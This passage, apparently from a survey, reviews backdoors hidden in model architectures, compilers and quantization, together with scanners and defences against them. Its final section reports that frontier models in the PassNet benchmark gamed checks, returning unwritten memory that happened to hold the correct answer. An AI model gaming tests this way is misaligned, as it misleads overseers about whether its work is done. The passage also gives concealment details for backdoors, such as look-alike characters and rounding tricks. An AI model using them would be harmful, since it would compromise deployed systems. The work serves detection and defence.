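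In the second part, the researchers explained what an architectural backdoor does and gave participants two minutes to examine each architecture. Participants identified the backdoor in 11 of 30 reviews of malicious code, or 37%, but were unsure in about half of those cases. They also suspected something harmless in 10 of 25 reviews of clean code. They often suspected a line that downloads trained weights from a link and unexplained constants for rescaling images.

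Some backdoors were much easier to find than others. Participants found the one in EfficientNetV2 in four of five reviews and the one in ConvNeXt in four of six, but they found the one in GoogLeNet in only one of eight. The GoogLeNet backdoor's detector read the network's output scores instead of the image, so there was no suspicious path from the input. The backdoor in SwinTransformer used Cyrillic and Coptic letters that look like a Latin "x", so several variables appeared to be the same one. The code editor warned about the unusual characters, but participants identified the backdoor in only one of six reviews.

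In 2026, Briglia and colleagues repeated the study with ten PhD students, one master's student and three people from industry. They used code for Qwen3-VL and for BLIP, the model in their image search experiment. This time, each pair was a clean and a backdoored version of the same file, so the architecture's reputation could not affect the choice.

The participants had 15 minutes to examine all four files. Eight of the 14 preferred the backdoored Qwen3-VL and ten preferred the backdoored BLIP. In total, 18 of 28 choices favored the backdoored version, which is not clearly different from chance. Nobody raised a security concern. The researchers then warned the participants about a possible backdoor and gave them five more minutes. One person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP.

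This is a poor result given how much help the participants had. The researchers had already picked out the right files for them, whereas in practice a reviewer might have to search a whole repository and its dependencies. The malicious code changed only 1% to 1.5% of each file and matched the style of the surrounding code.

The participants also had both versions, so a program that compares files line by line would have listed the changes in seconds. A real user could run the same comparison on a downloaded architecture if a trusted original exists. Comparison is therefore far more promising than unaided reading, although it can't help with a new architecture.

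Both groups of researchers caution that their samples are too small for statistical conclusions. Reviewers had two minutes per architecture in one study and twenty minutes for four long files in the other, which is closer to a quick look before installing something than to a security review. The studies are good evidence that casual inspection misses these backdoors, but they don't show how well a trained security reviewer would do with several days.

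### Language models and diagrams

In January 2024, Langford and colleagues also gave the six backdoored architectures to two chatbots, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard. They tried three prompts, ranging from a simple question about whether anything looked suspicious to a full explanation with an example of a backdoor detector. GPT-3.5 noticed only the look-alike letters and suggested that they were a typo. Bard identified three backdoors with each of the two simpler prompts, but with the most detailed prompt it identified only two and twice refused to answer.

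Langford and colleagues conclude that language models outperform humans at this task, but their results support this only for Bard. Bard often pointed to harmless components too, and the researchers gave the chatbots no clean architectures, so its false alarm rate is unknown. Both models are obsolete and current ones are much better at reading code, so the test is a poor guide to what an automated reviewer could find today.

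A reviewer can also look at a diagram of the network, but Torchviz draws only components that have weights, which leaves out most architectural backdoors. Netron can draw the full computation graph of an ONNX file, but large graphs are hard to read. Langford and colleagues also show that part of YOLOv5, a harmless and popular object detector, looks much like a backdoor. They recommend checking the graph after the compiler has optimized it. This version is closer to the program that will run, but the optimizations make it harder to understand.

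They also suggest a way to narrow the search. A detector that has to work with any weights can read only the original input, the final scores or the output of layers that the victim will not retrain, so a reviewer can trace where those values go and ignore the rest. This helps less with a large language model that the victim uses with its published weights, because the attacker can then work out what any internal value means.

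### Scanning graphs and running models

Guardian, a scanner from the security company Protect AI, examines a model's graph instead of its weights. Since late 2024, it has searched ONNX and TensorFlow files on Hugging Face for structures that resemble architectural backdoors. According to a six-month report cited by Childress and colleagues, Guardian had checked 4.47 million model versions and raised 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" findings in 51,700 models.

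The total appears to include security problems other than backdoors, and nobody has publicly shown that any of the suspected architectural backdoors can be triggered. One flagged file, SoccerTwos, is publicly available, and Childress and colleagues treat it and similar cases as suspicious rather than confirmed. Without a set of files known to be clean or malicious, the findings can't be used to measure how many backdoors Guardian misses or how often it raises a false alarm.

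A scanner that matches known structures can also miss a backdoor because an attacker can build the same logic in many ways. Langford and colleagues ran an automated search for ways to build a NAND gate from four standard operations. They found 1,067 that work exactly and 7,709 that work with a small error. A list of forbidden structures would be unlikely to cover all of these, and longer combinations would be even harder to cover.

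Briglia and colleagues built a detector that monitors the model while it runs. Their attack adds a vector to the model's internal state at one layer, which disrupts how the state normally changes from layer to layer. The detector measures how similar the state's direction is from one layer to the next. It learns the normal pattern from clean requests and flags any request that departs from it.

| Model and attack | Triggered requests caught | False alarms on clean requests |
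|---|---|---|
| BLIP, biased image search | 92.4% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-VL, refusing questions | 100% | 2.6% |

For Qwen3-VL, the word that contributed most to the alarm was the trigger in 499 of 500 cases, so an alarm could lead an investigator straight to the backdoor. But false alarms would be a serious problem if attacks were rare. If one request in 10,000 contained the trigger, a false-alarm rate of 2.6% would produce about 260 false alarms for every real one.

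This detector examines the model in use, so it avoids the mistake of scanning an earlier version. But it can find the backdoor only when somebody triggers it, which may be too late if the first attack does the damage. It also needs access to the model's internal states, which a service that runs fully compiled code may not expose. An attacker who expected such a detector could try to spread the change over several layers so that no single step stands out.

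### Scanners for open-weight language models

In February 2026, Microsoft presented a scanner for language models whose weights are public. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner, which is designed to find sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. It relies on the observations that such models tend to memorize the poisoned examples from their training, and that the trigger causes unusual patterns in their output probabilities and in their attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others.

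The scanner first gets the model to reproduce text it has memorized and picks out short passages that might contain a trigger. It then scores each passage by how strongly that passage produces the unusual patterns. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the scanner returns a ranked list of possible triggers and needs no further training or prior knowledge of the backdoor's behavior. Not needing that knowledge is an important advantage over a test for one particular kind of harm, since an auditor seldom knows what an attacker wanted.

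According to AI News, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and outperformed two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan. On models trained to write vulnerable code, it reconstructed working triggers for most of the sleeper agents. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still pass all 13 about a quarter of the time. The scanner works best on fixed triggers. ImpNet's text trigger is not fixed, because it depends on the spacing of a repeated word, which can be almost any word.

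Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes its target as hidden behavior that an attacker puts into the weights during training. It treats malicious code in model files as a separate problem and recommends malware scanning for it. Both checks can miss an architectural backdoor. Its trigger need not appear in any training text, so the model has no poisoned example to reproduce, and a few operations added to a graph are not malware in the usual sense. The same is true of a backdoor from a malicious compiler. Scanning the exact deployed program would not solve this, because the scanner starts its search for triggers with text the model has memorized.

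The gate edit by Wang and colleagues might be easier to catch. They fine-tuned their models on prompts that contained the trigger word, so a model might reproduce that word even at full precision. But the scanner would still have to detect the trigger's effect, and in the attack's best cases the trigger barely changed the answers in eager execution. Scanning the compiled model could help if the scanner can still read the model's attention.

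The quantization attacks by Egashira and colleagues have no trigger phrase to reconstruct, because rounding itself activates the bad behavior. A trigger scanner is therefore unsuitable even for the quantized model, and an auditor would have to test that model's ordinary answers.

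## Observations of deployed models and reported incidents

Compilers and quantizers sometimes change a model's behavior without any tampering. Some of these accidents involved models with millions of users, and they give a rough idea of how much a running model's behavior can differ from that of its published weights. Attackers have also compromised machine-learning software, though in one well-documented case the malicious code copied files and did not alter models.

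### Popular models that change their answers after compilation

Chen and colleagues, who built the DcL-BD attack, also looked for unintended changes caused by compilation. In January 2025 they selected 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, from publishers such as Google, Microsoft and Meta. One of them, a Microsoft ResNet, had more than 220 million downloads. The researchers compiled each model, unaltered, with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU.

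Ordinary pictures would have revealed little. In the untampered networks that Chen and colleagues trained for their other experiments, compilation changed the label of at most 6 test images in 10,000. They therefore searched for inputs on which the two highest scores nearly tie. Starting from 100 ImageNet photographs, they adjusted each picture by gradient descent to reduce

(s₁ − s₂)²,

where s₁ is the model's highest score and s₂ the second highest. The researchers then ran the adjusted picture through the original and compiled models and kept it if the labels differed.

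The researchers then tested how much of the picture mattered. They ranked the pixels by their effect on the gap between the two scores, replaced the least important ones with random values, and checked whether the label still changed after compilation. They repeated this as long as the label changed at least 80% of the time, and called the remaining pixels a "natural trigger". They found one in 31 of the 100 models.

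The term "natural trigger" is misleading. The trigger in a BadNets or DcL-BD attack is a small pattern that makes the model assign almost any picture to a class the attacker chose. A natural trigger takes up much of the picture and only makes the compiled and uncompiled models disagree. In one published example, the researchers could randomize 25,373 features. If these are pixels in a standard 224 by 224 picture, about half the picture had to stay fixed. The other half can be filled in an astronomical number of ways, as Chen and colleagues point out, but nearly all of the resulting pictures are half noise, and no user would submit one by chance.

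The disagreement also persists through a surprising amount of randomization. Putting random values in half of a picture would normally change the scores much more than a compiler does, and so break the tie, unless the model almost completely ignores those pixels.

The figure of 31 measures how often this particular search succeeded. The other 69 models may also have such inputs, since almost any classifier probably has some near the boundaries between its classes. This explanation fits a test in which Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three small networks and still found between 88 and 126 natural triggers per 1,000 inputs, because fine-tuning moves the boundaries but can't remove them.

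"Compilation-sensitive input" would be a more accurate name. An attacker who can alter a whole image might use such an input to cause an error that the developer can't reproduce in the uncompiled model. But the attacker could usually alter the image to fool both the compiled and uncompiled models, which is easier.

### A compiler fault in Claude

In August and early September 2025, Claude users complained that the model's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three separate bugs, one of which involved a compiler. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and the compiler bug affected only Google's chips, called TPUs.

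A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a sampler then picks one of the more probable tokens at random. Anthropic used an approximate version of an operation called top-k to find those tokens quickly. The approximation was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens, but it sometimes dropped the most probable one.

Part of the problem was a mismatch in precision. Claude computed the probabilities in bfloat16, but the TPU's processors work natively with 32-bit numbers. The compiler, XLA, converts some operations to 32 bits by default to save time, so different operations could rank different tokens highest. For example, scores of 20.06 and 20.03 are different at 32 bits, but both round to 20 in bfloat16.

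In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that tokens were disappearing when the sampler was set to always choose the most probable token, and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround while rewriting the sampling code because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in the approximate top-k operation, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

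The fault was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed that the fault had affected Claude Haiku 3.5, and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company withdrew the new code from Haiku on September 4 and from Opus on September 12. It also withdrew the code from Sonnet as a precaution, though it had not reproduced the fault there. It then replaced the approximate operation with an exact one and ran more of the sampling in 32-bit precision.

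A weight audit would have found nothing wrong, because nobody had changed the weights. A check of the compiled network's scores might also have missed the fault if it stopped before the sampler chose a token.

Anthropic's own tests also missed the problem. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes the company as saying that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a wrong token may not ruin the final answer. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

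The other two bugs made the pattern of complaints confusing. The first sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of users of the programming tool Claude Code had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The second, a faulty setting on TPU servers, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

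InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which check a small piece of code against known answers. A test comparing approximate top-k with exact top-k might have caught the fault, but only if it covered the affected batch sizes and configurations.

### Public models that mix users' requests

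Küchler and colleagues built backdoors that pass data between users whose requests share a batch. They also checked whether any public models do this by accident, using a program that traces which users' inputs can influence each number in a model's graph. They ran it on 519 repositories of ONNX models from Hugging Face, which contained 1,680 distinct files.

The program proved that 361 files keep users' requests separate and found that 269 do not. It reached neither conclusion for the other 1,050, which happens when, for instance, the graph contains an operation the program has no rule for or a table whose size isn't fixed in advance.

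All the leakage came from a standard operation for dynamic quantization, which rounds a network's internal values to 8 bits while the model runs. The operation sets its scale from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, so one user's request affects how it rounds another's. If a request with values between 0 and 1 runs alone, the operation rounds them to 256 levels about 0.004 apart. If another request in the batch produces a value of 10, the levels are about 0.04 apart for both requests, and a 0.50 in the first becomes 0.51.

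Küchler and colleagues regard this leak as unintended and probably difficult to exploit. Even so, an answer from any of these models can depend on who else is using the service at the time.

### Knowledge that returns after quantization

Developers sometimes want to remove material such as private data, copyrighted text or instructions for making weapons from a finished model. Retraining without this material is expensive, so they use unlearning, which usually means fine-tuning the model until it no longer reproduces the material. Researchers have found that quantization can undo this. They made the unlearned models themselves rather than testing deployed products, but nobody designed these models to behave differently after quantization.

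Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested six unlearning methods on models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With the methods that include a constraint to preserve the model's other abilities, the models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. One method left 13% of the knowledge of the novels, and quantization raised this to about 89%.

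The cause is similar to the principle behind the attacks by Egashira and colleagues, whose repair stage hides a behavior by moving weights only within their rounding intervals. Unlearning also moves weights very little, because larger changes would damage the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues note that common unlearning tests use a learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, of at most 0.00001. The peak rate in training Llama 3 8B was 0.0003. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that many of the changed weights then round to the same values as the original ones, so the quantized model is nearly the same as the model before unlearning.

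Let Δ be the distance between neighboring permitted values and δ the amount by which unlearning moves a weight. If δ is smaller than Δ and the weight is equally likely to start anywhere in its rounding interval, it leaves the interval with probability

δ/Δ.

If the change in each weight, δ, is a tenth of the 4-bit rounding interval, Δ, nine weights in ten go back to their old rounded values. With 8 bits, the permitted values are sixteen times closer together, so the same change covers 1.6 intervals and every such weight rounds to a new value. This agrees with Khan and Sohel's (2026) tests of seven methods on Llama 3 8B in *DurableUn*, where rounding to 8 bits was harmless but rounding to 4 bits brought back content in models that had passed an audit at 16 bits.

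The size of the effect varies widely. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports a rise from about 13% to 54% on the news articles. In *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), knowledge returned with every method that used ordinary gradient training, but the gaps were only 0.06 to 0.07. The unlearning method in *KUDA* (2026) appears to avoid the problem. Its results changed little at 8 or 4 bits, both on the material Zhang and colleagues used and on a test of hazardous knowledge, although 4-bit rounding made the model somewhat less useful in general.

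Quantization does not always reverse unlearning, but a developer who has checked only the full-precision model can't know whether it will. An attacker may be able to recover the unlearned material with just a free quantization tool.

### One model name, many hosts

Many people never run open models themselves, but send requests to a hosting company and see only the text it returns. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tracked 29 providers in late 2025 and found that 23 hosted DeepSeek-V3.1. They measured differences in price, speed and maximum text length, but not in answer quality.

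Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the answers. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Llama models, using Meta's published weights as the reference. For one of their tests, they asked the service and the reference model to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia, ten times each on average. They then counted how many characters matched, position by position, in pairs of continuations of the same passage. Let R be the average count for two texts from the reference model, H for two from the host, and C for one from each. The distance between the two models is

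R + H − 2C.

If the host runs the reference model in the same way, the three averages are equal and the distance is zero, apart from chance variation. If the host's texts resemble one another more than they resemble the reference texts, the distance grows. Gao and colleagues flagged a service only if it differed from both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the reference.

| Host | Services tested | Services flagged |
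|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure | 4 | 0 |
| Deepinfra | 4 | 0 |
| Together | 4 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Eleven of the 31 services differed from the reference. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Perplexity's continuations of a given passage were unusually alike, which may mean that it sampled tokens differently rather than used different weights. Only Fireworks and Together had disclosed changes that affect the answers. Fireworks reused stored answers to similar requests, and Together quantized its models.

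Together passed every test despite this. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded the company, though the paper states that none of the hosts saw the results before publication. A pass does not prove that the models are identical. In simulations with known changes such as quantization, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%, and it did worse when it had to compare characters instead of tokens, as with these services.

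A year later, hosts still differed. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) cites scores that the company Artificial Analysis measured for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on a mathematics competition. The median score was 93.3% at each of eight hosts, 83.3% at Google Vertex and 80.0% at Amazon. Groq and Azure initially scored lower but later reached 93.3%. They were presumably serving the same weights throughout, so the way they ran the model probably caused the lower scores.

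Outsiders can seldom identify the cause of such a difference. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared pairs of services that offered the same model at different declared precisions. A program could tell two versions of Qwen3-235B apart perfectly from a few answers, but it did only moderately better than guessing on two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2. The services in each pair came from different companies, so the program may have detected differences in the companies' software rather than in precision.

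*Ventor-QTest* (2026) lists things a host might be doing, including running the right weights on different software, quantizing the model without disclosing it, and serving a different model altogether. *API-TAIL* (2026) tested 26 services from honest hosts, and its main obstacle was that such hosts have no single standard way of running a model. This variation makes backdoors harder to find, because an odd answer from a hosted model has so many innocent explanations that few people would suspect an attack.

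### A malicious copy of a compiler package

Between December 25 and 30, 2022, people who installed the test release of PyTorch on Linux received an outsider's package in place of the one containing Triton, the compiler that Inductor uses to produce GPU code (PyTorch, 2022). PyTorch distributed the real package, torchtriton, from its own server. The outsider uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, and Python's installer gave PyPI priority over PyTorch's server. The stable release was unaffected.

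The malicious program ran when somebody loaded Triton, which PyTorch did not do by default. It collected the computer's name, the username and the environment variables, which often include passwords for other services. It also read the password file, up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and the directory that normally holds the keys for logging in to other machines. It sent all of this out disguised as requests for internet addresses. According to the security company Wiz (2022), the uploader denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data.

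PyTorch's account describes no change to any model or to the code that Triton produced, so this was data theft rather than a neural network backdoor. But the attacker had replaced a working part of the compiler on other people's machines, the kind of access that Clifford and colleagues assumed in the ImpNet experiment. With that access, the attacker could have tried to alter compiled models. Stolen login keys could also have given the attacker access to other projects' code or published models.

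The incident is evidence only that the first step of a compiler attack is feasible. An attacker who wanted to plant something like ImpNet would still have had to make the altered compiler work on models they had never seen. The package was also available for only about five days.

### What a lack of confirmed cases can mean

Clifford, Chen, Egashira, Langford and their colleagues all demonstrated their attacks on their own copies of models and tools. The closest thing to real cases are the suspicious files that Guardian flagged, which remain unconfirmed. The absence of confirmed cases is reassuring only to the extent that people would be likely to notice a real backdoor.

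Suppose that someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that at least one such backdoor is in use. Let d be the probability that, if one were in use, somebody would have found it and published the finding. If no such report exists, the chance falls to

(1 − d)/(2 − d).

If d is 90%, the chance drops to 9%. If d is 5%, the chance drops only to 49%, so this person learns almost nothing from the silence. The starting figure of 50% is arbitrary, but d has a similar effect with other starting figures.

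For a backdoor with a secret trigger, d is probably low. Küchler and colleagues say that most models on public sites receive limited scrutiny, and their own scan looked only for leakage between requests. The comparisons of hosts used only ordinary prompts. *Ventor-QTest* warns that a dishonest host could also recognize likely test requests and send them to a clean model.

The accidents and the theft were discovered because they left signs that a well-hidden backdoor would not. Claude's faults affected so many ordinary conversations that users complained, and Anthropic still took weeks to find the causes. The fake torchtriton package was on a public site under a name that PyTorch's developers knew. A compiled model that misbehaves only when an attacker submits a particular input would draw few complaints, and its owner might take a single strange answer for an ordinary mistake.

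The lack of reported incidents is stronger evidence against quantization attacks that work without a trigger phrase, at least when the change is as obvious as constant advertising, because any user of a popular model could notice it. A model that writes slightly less secure code could go unnoticed for much longer.

Attackers may also have had little reason to try. The person who uploaded the fake torchtriton package could collect login keys immediately, without knowing anything about neural networks. A backdoor in a compiled model takes more skill to build, and it is useful only if the right victim deploys the model and the attacker can later get an input to it. A lack of confirmed cases could therefore be explained equally well by attackers choosing easier methods or by poor detection, and no public evidence distinguishes the two explanations.

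## Tests of defenses

A user can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Before deploying a downloaded model, they can change its weights slightly, train it further on trusted data, or run it in a way the attacker did not prepare for. These measures can work against weights crafted to exploit an uncompromised quantizer, compiler or GPU, because such attacks rely on finely adjusted numbers. They do almost nothing against a malicious compiler or architecture, so the user has to check the build or the computation graph instead.

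### Noise before quantization

The defense that takes the least work is to add a small random number to every weight before rounding. Egashira and colleagues tried this on the version of Phi-2 that they had trained to write insecure code after quantization. They drew the noise from a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation σ, then quantized the model with LLM.int8(). The HumanEval column shows how many programming problems the quantized model still solved.

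| σ | Secure code, full precision | Secure code, 8 bits | HumanEval, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | 18.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.0001 | 97.9% | 32.6% | 47.0% |
| 0.001 | 98.4% | 97.5% | 47.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 98.8% | 13.8% |

Adding noise with σ = 0.001 removed the attack without reducing the model's programming ability. Ten times as much noise ruined the model, although its security score stayed high.

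The noise works because it pushes weights out of the intervals that the attacker calculated. In the earlier example, the attacker lowered a weight to 0.05, which still rounded to 1/3 because all values between 0 and 2/3 do. A random change of −0.1 moves the weight to −0.05, which rounds to −1/3, so the malicious unit no longer fires.

Real intervals are much narrower. In a Qwen model with three billion weights, they average about 0.0007 under LLM.int8() and 0.007 under NF4. If a weight is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of 0.0007, noise with σ = 0.0001 pushes it out about 12% of the time, and noise with σ = 0.001 about 74% of the time. The attacker arranged the roundings to work together, but noise changes them at random, so the new errors mostly cancel, as ordinary rounding errors do. Under NF4, noise with σ = 0.001 would push out only about one in nine weights if they were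 spread evenly across their intervals. The noise probably still works because the repair stage leaves many weights at or near the ends of their intervals.

The right amount of noise depends on the model. In tests of the GGUF attack, σ = 0.001 restored the Qwen model's security with little loss of performance. For Llama 3.1 8B, 0.0001 was enough, and 0.001 noticeably damaged the model. The researchers found these levels by measuring the attack at each one. A user who doesn't know the malicious behavior cannot do this, but could instead choose the most noise that leaves benchmark scores intact. That would have been enough for all three models in these tests.

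### Attacks that survive noise

Later attacks on language models that rely on rounding intervals are no harder to stop with noise than earlier ones. In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) tested several defenses on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights against the 2024 attack by Egashira and colleagues, the 2026 attack by Song and colleagues, and Q-Misalign. Noise with σ = 0.001 cut the attack success rate, averaged over three quantizers, to below 6% in 35 of 36 combinations of model, attack and behavior, and to 10.9% in the other. With σ = 0.0001, the rate was still as high as 48%.

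Noise did little against the attack in *Widening the Gap*, which doesn't depend on narrow intervals. The attack inserts outliers, which are unusually large weights. In the earlier block of 0.40, −0.18, 0.06 and 0.22, with permitted values −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, an attacker who raises the first weight to 4.0 also raises the scale to 4.0. The other three weights, divided by 4, become −0.045, 0.015 and 0.055, and all round to zero, much as if they had been pruned. The weight 0.22 would have to exceed 1.0 to round to 0.5, so a random change of 0.001 makes no difference.

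Seo and colleagues compared the defenses on eight combinations in which this attack had worked. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

| Defense | Attack success rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 63.4% |
| Noise, σ = 0.001 | 58.7% | 62.0% |
| QVec | 65.6% | 62.3% |
| QuantGuard | 69.4% | 63.3% |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 6.9% | 63.6% |
| ReQOR, all directions | 0.3% | 64.0% |

QVec shifts the weights to counteract the changes quantization makes, and QuantGuard searches for better rounding choices. Seo and colleagues suggest that QuantGuard fails because the outlier spreads the permitted values so far apart that choosing between neighboring ones cannot help.

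Noise can also fail against older attacks on image classifiers. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), which introduced QVec, tested the 2021 attack by Hong and colleagues on a MobileNetV2 network. At 4 bits, noise lowered the attack's success rate only from 97.9% to 93.3%. At 8 bits, it lowered the rate to 34.6%, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from 86.4% to 66.2%. Hong and colleagues trained the full-precision and quantized versions together instead of pushing weights up to calculated limits, which may be why noise did so little to stop the attack. EFRAP, a defense that changes which way weights round, lowered the success rate to 1.5% at 4 bits and 1.3% at 8 bits, but it is designed for image classifiers, not text-generating models.

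### Restoring part of the full-precision computation

ReQOR makes up for some of what quantization changed. Let W be the full-precision weights of one layer, Ŵ the quantized weights, and x the layer's input. Quantization changes the layer's output by

c(x) = (W − Ŵ)x.

The defender runs 50 harmless prompts through the quantized model and records this difference at every layer. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, then finds the directions in which the differences are largest. If the columns of a matrix B contain the chosen directions, the repaired layer computes

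Ŵx + BBᵀ(W − Ŵ)x.

This defense matches the full-precision layer along the chosen directions and the quantized layer along all others. The defender doesn't need to know what the attack does. In three test cases, restoring the 32 strongest directions in each layer reduced attack success to zero, while restoring 32 random ones left it at 12%, 64% and 85%.

The repair increased the quantized models' average size from 2.81 gibibytes to 2.90 with 32 directions restored per layer, and to 4.90 with all of them restored. The same models take 9.74 gibibytes without quantization at 32 bits per weight, or about 4.87 at 16 bits. Restoring every direction therefore saves no memory compared with an unquantized 16-bit model, so restoring 32 is more useful.

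Seo and colleagues did not test an attacker who expects ReQOR and keeps the harmful differences small on ordinary prompts. Adding a secret trigger phrase might achieve this, since the 50 harmless prompts would not contain it. ReQOR also relies on the full-precision model being clean, so it would restore any backdoor already active there.

### Fine-tuning on clean data

Fine-tuning is very effective against backdoors that depend on a near-tie between two scores. Möller and colleagues fine-tuned their hardware-backdoored classifiers on a small amount of clean data. One gradient step, a single update of the weights, left 5.98% of the backdoors working in ViT, 0.34% in ResNet-18 and none in EfficientNet. After three steps, less than 1% worked in any of them. The attack works only if the two scores agree to within a rounding error, and almost any update separates them by more than that.

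Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the later layers of their seven backdoored language models on a small trusted dataset. Under PyTorch's compiler, the average attack success rate fell from about 85% to 0.6%, with a maximum of 2%, and the models still answered clean prompts correctly. These models were trained only to make two-way decisions, so a defender might need more data to repair a general chatbot.

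DcL-BD was harder to remove. Its designers fine-tuned three networks with compiled backdoors whose triggers had worked almost every time. Afterward, the triggers worked 24.4%, 18.4% and 4.8% of the time, compared with about 10%, 10% and 1% in clean networks. The guard bias may explain this. It keeps certain units inactive on clean images, so training on those images does little to change what happens when the units become active.

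Some quantization attacks are designed to survive fine-tuning. *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* presents one, Q-Misalign, which is meant to leave the quantized model easy to misuse even if the user fine-tunes the model before quantizing it. Adding noise stopped this attack in tests by Seo and colleagues, so a defense that takes almost no computation may work where a more demanding one, such as fine-tuning, fails.

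Adding noise to the weights or fine-tuning them does not affect ImpNet, because the infected compiler adds its detector after the user has finished changing the weights. QuRA's malicious quantizer also fits its rounding to whatever weights it receives. An architectural detector made of fixed operations has no weights for either defense to change.

### Changing how the model runs

A user can also disturb the computation without changing the weights. Möller and colleagues added noise to the images given to their hardware-backdoored networks. They measured the noise in units in the last place, the gaps between neighboring numbers that a computer can store. The backdoors kept working with noise of up to about 1,000 units, roughly one part in 10,000 of a pixel's value, and quickly stopped working beyond that. This threshold is much smaller than one of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image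 file, so noise too small to see may be enough to disable the backdoors.

Wang and colleagues added noise to the numbers that represent a prompt inside a language model. The average attack success rate fell from 85.0% to 47.1%, but the effect varied widely between models. The rate fell from 92% to 25% for Llama 3.2 3B but only from 79% to 78% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The noise also lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy on clean prompts from 100% to 83%.

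Changing the batch size has even less predictable effects. When Möller and colleagues filled a batch with copies of the target image, the success rate stayed near 100%, fell to about 50% or 20%, or dropped almost to zero, depending on the network and the pair of GPUs. Running the 32-bit networks partly in lower precision left about 25% of the backdoors working in ViT, 20% in EfficientNet and 10% in ResNet-18.

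Wang and colleagues tested higher precision as a defense, since it should shrink the differences between eager and compiled execution. The trigger still produced the attacker's answer 77.1% of the time in compiled models. In eager execution, the share of triggered prompts answered correctly fell from 89.1% to 23.0%, so the backdoor now worked about equally often in both modes. Higher precision is therefore a poor defense but a promising step in an audit, because a scanner might then find the backdoor without compiling the model.

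These changes do not affect a detector that reads the input directly unless they damage the trigger, as noise could do to ImpNet's image trigger.

### Testing the deployed artifact

Egashira and colleagues recommend above all that users test the quantized model before deploying it, and that model-sharing sites do the same. Suppose the bad behavior appears in a share p of ordinary answers. The chance that n independent tests all miss it is

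(1 − p)ⁿ.

The GGUF attack made Llama 3.1 8B refuse at least 21% of harmless requests, so the chance that 20 such requests would all get normal answers is less than 1%. If a backdoor needs a secret trigger, ordinary requests never activate it, so testing with more of them does not help detect it.

The tester also has to measure the right behavior. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) partly solves this problem for adapters, which are small files of extra weights that a user adds to a base model. It describes an attack in which a disguised adapter misbehaves when the base model is quantized. The defense runs the adapter on both the full-precision base and the exact quantized base that the user plans to deploy. It then counts the wrong decisions that appear only in the quantized version and checks whether there are more than the user can tolerate.

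Other checks were much less useful against this attack. The malicious adapter's weight statistics were close to those of a harmless one, and removing its smallest weights left most of the attack intact. However, comparing decisions requires test questions with known answers and covers only the task those questions test, and the user has to repeat the comparison for every quantized base they deploy.

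### Wrong code that passes a comparison

Compiler developers also test their compilers by running the same inputs through the original and compiled networks and accepting the compiled version if the outputs agree closely enough. *PassNet* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that even code that computes nothing can pass such a test.

PassNet includes a benchmark in which language models write compiler passes. Each pass is a rule that replaces a given pattern in a computation graph with a faster one. A pass is valid if, for every possible input, the new graph's output differs from the old graph's by no more than a set tolerance.

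While developing the benchmark, Liu and colleagues found that 29% to 50% of submissions from frontier models exploited a loophole. Many called an existing library function instead of writing the optimization. A program that checks the code for forbidden calls caught 78% of the violations, and a monitor that tracks which operations run caught another 18%.

In the memory loophole, some flawed compiler passes reserved GPU memory for the answer and returned it without writing anything there. The test had just run the original network, and PyTorch reuses memory that a program no longer needs, so the reserved memory could still hold the correct answer from that run. When it did, the comparison found a match. Liu and colleagues fixed this by running the compiled version first.

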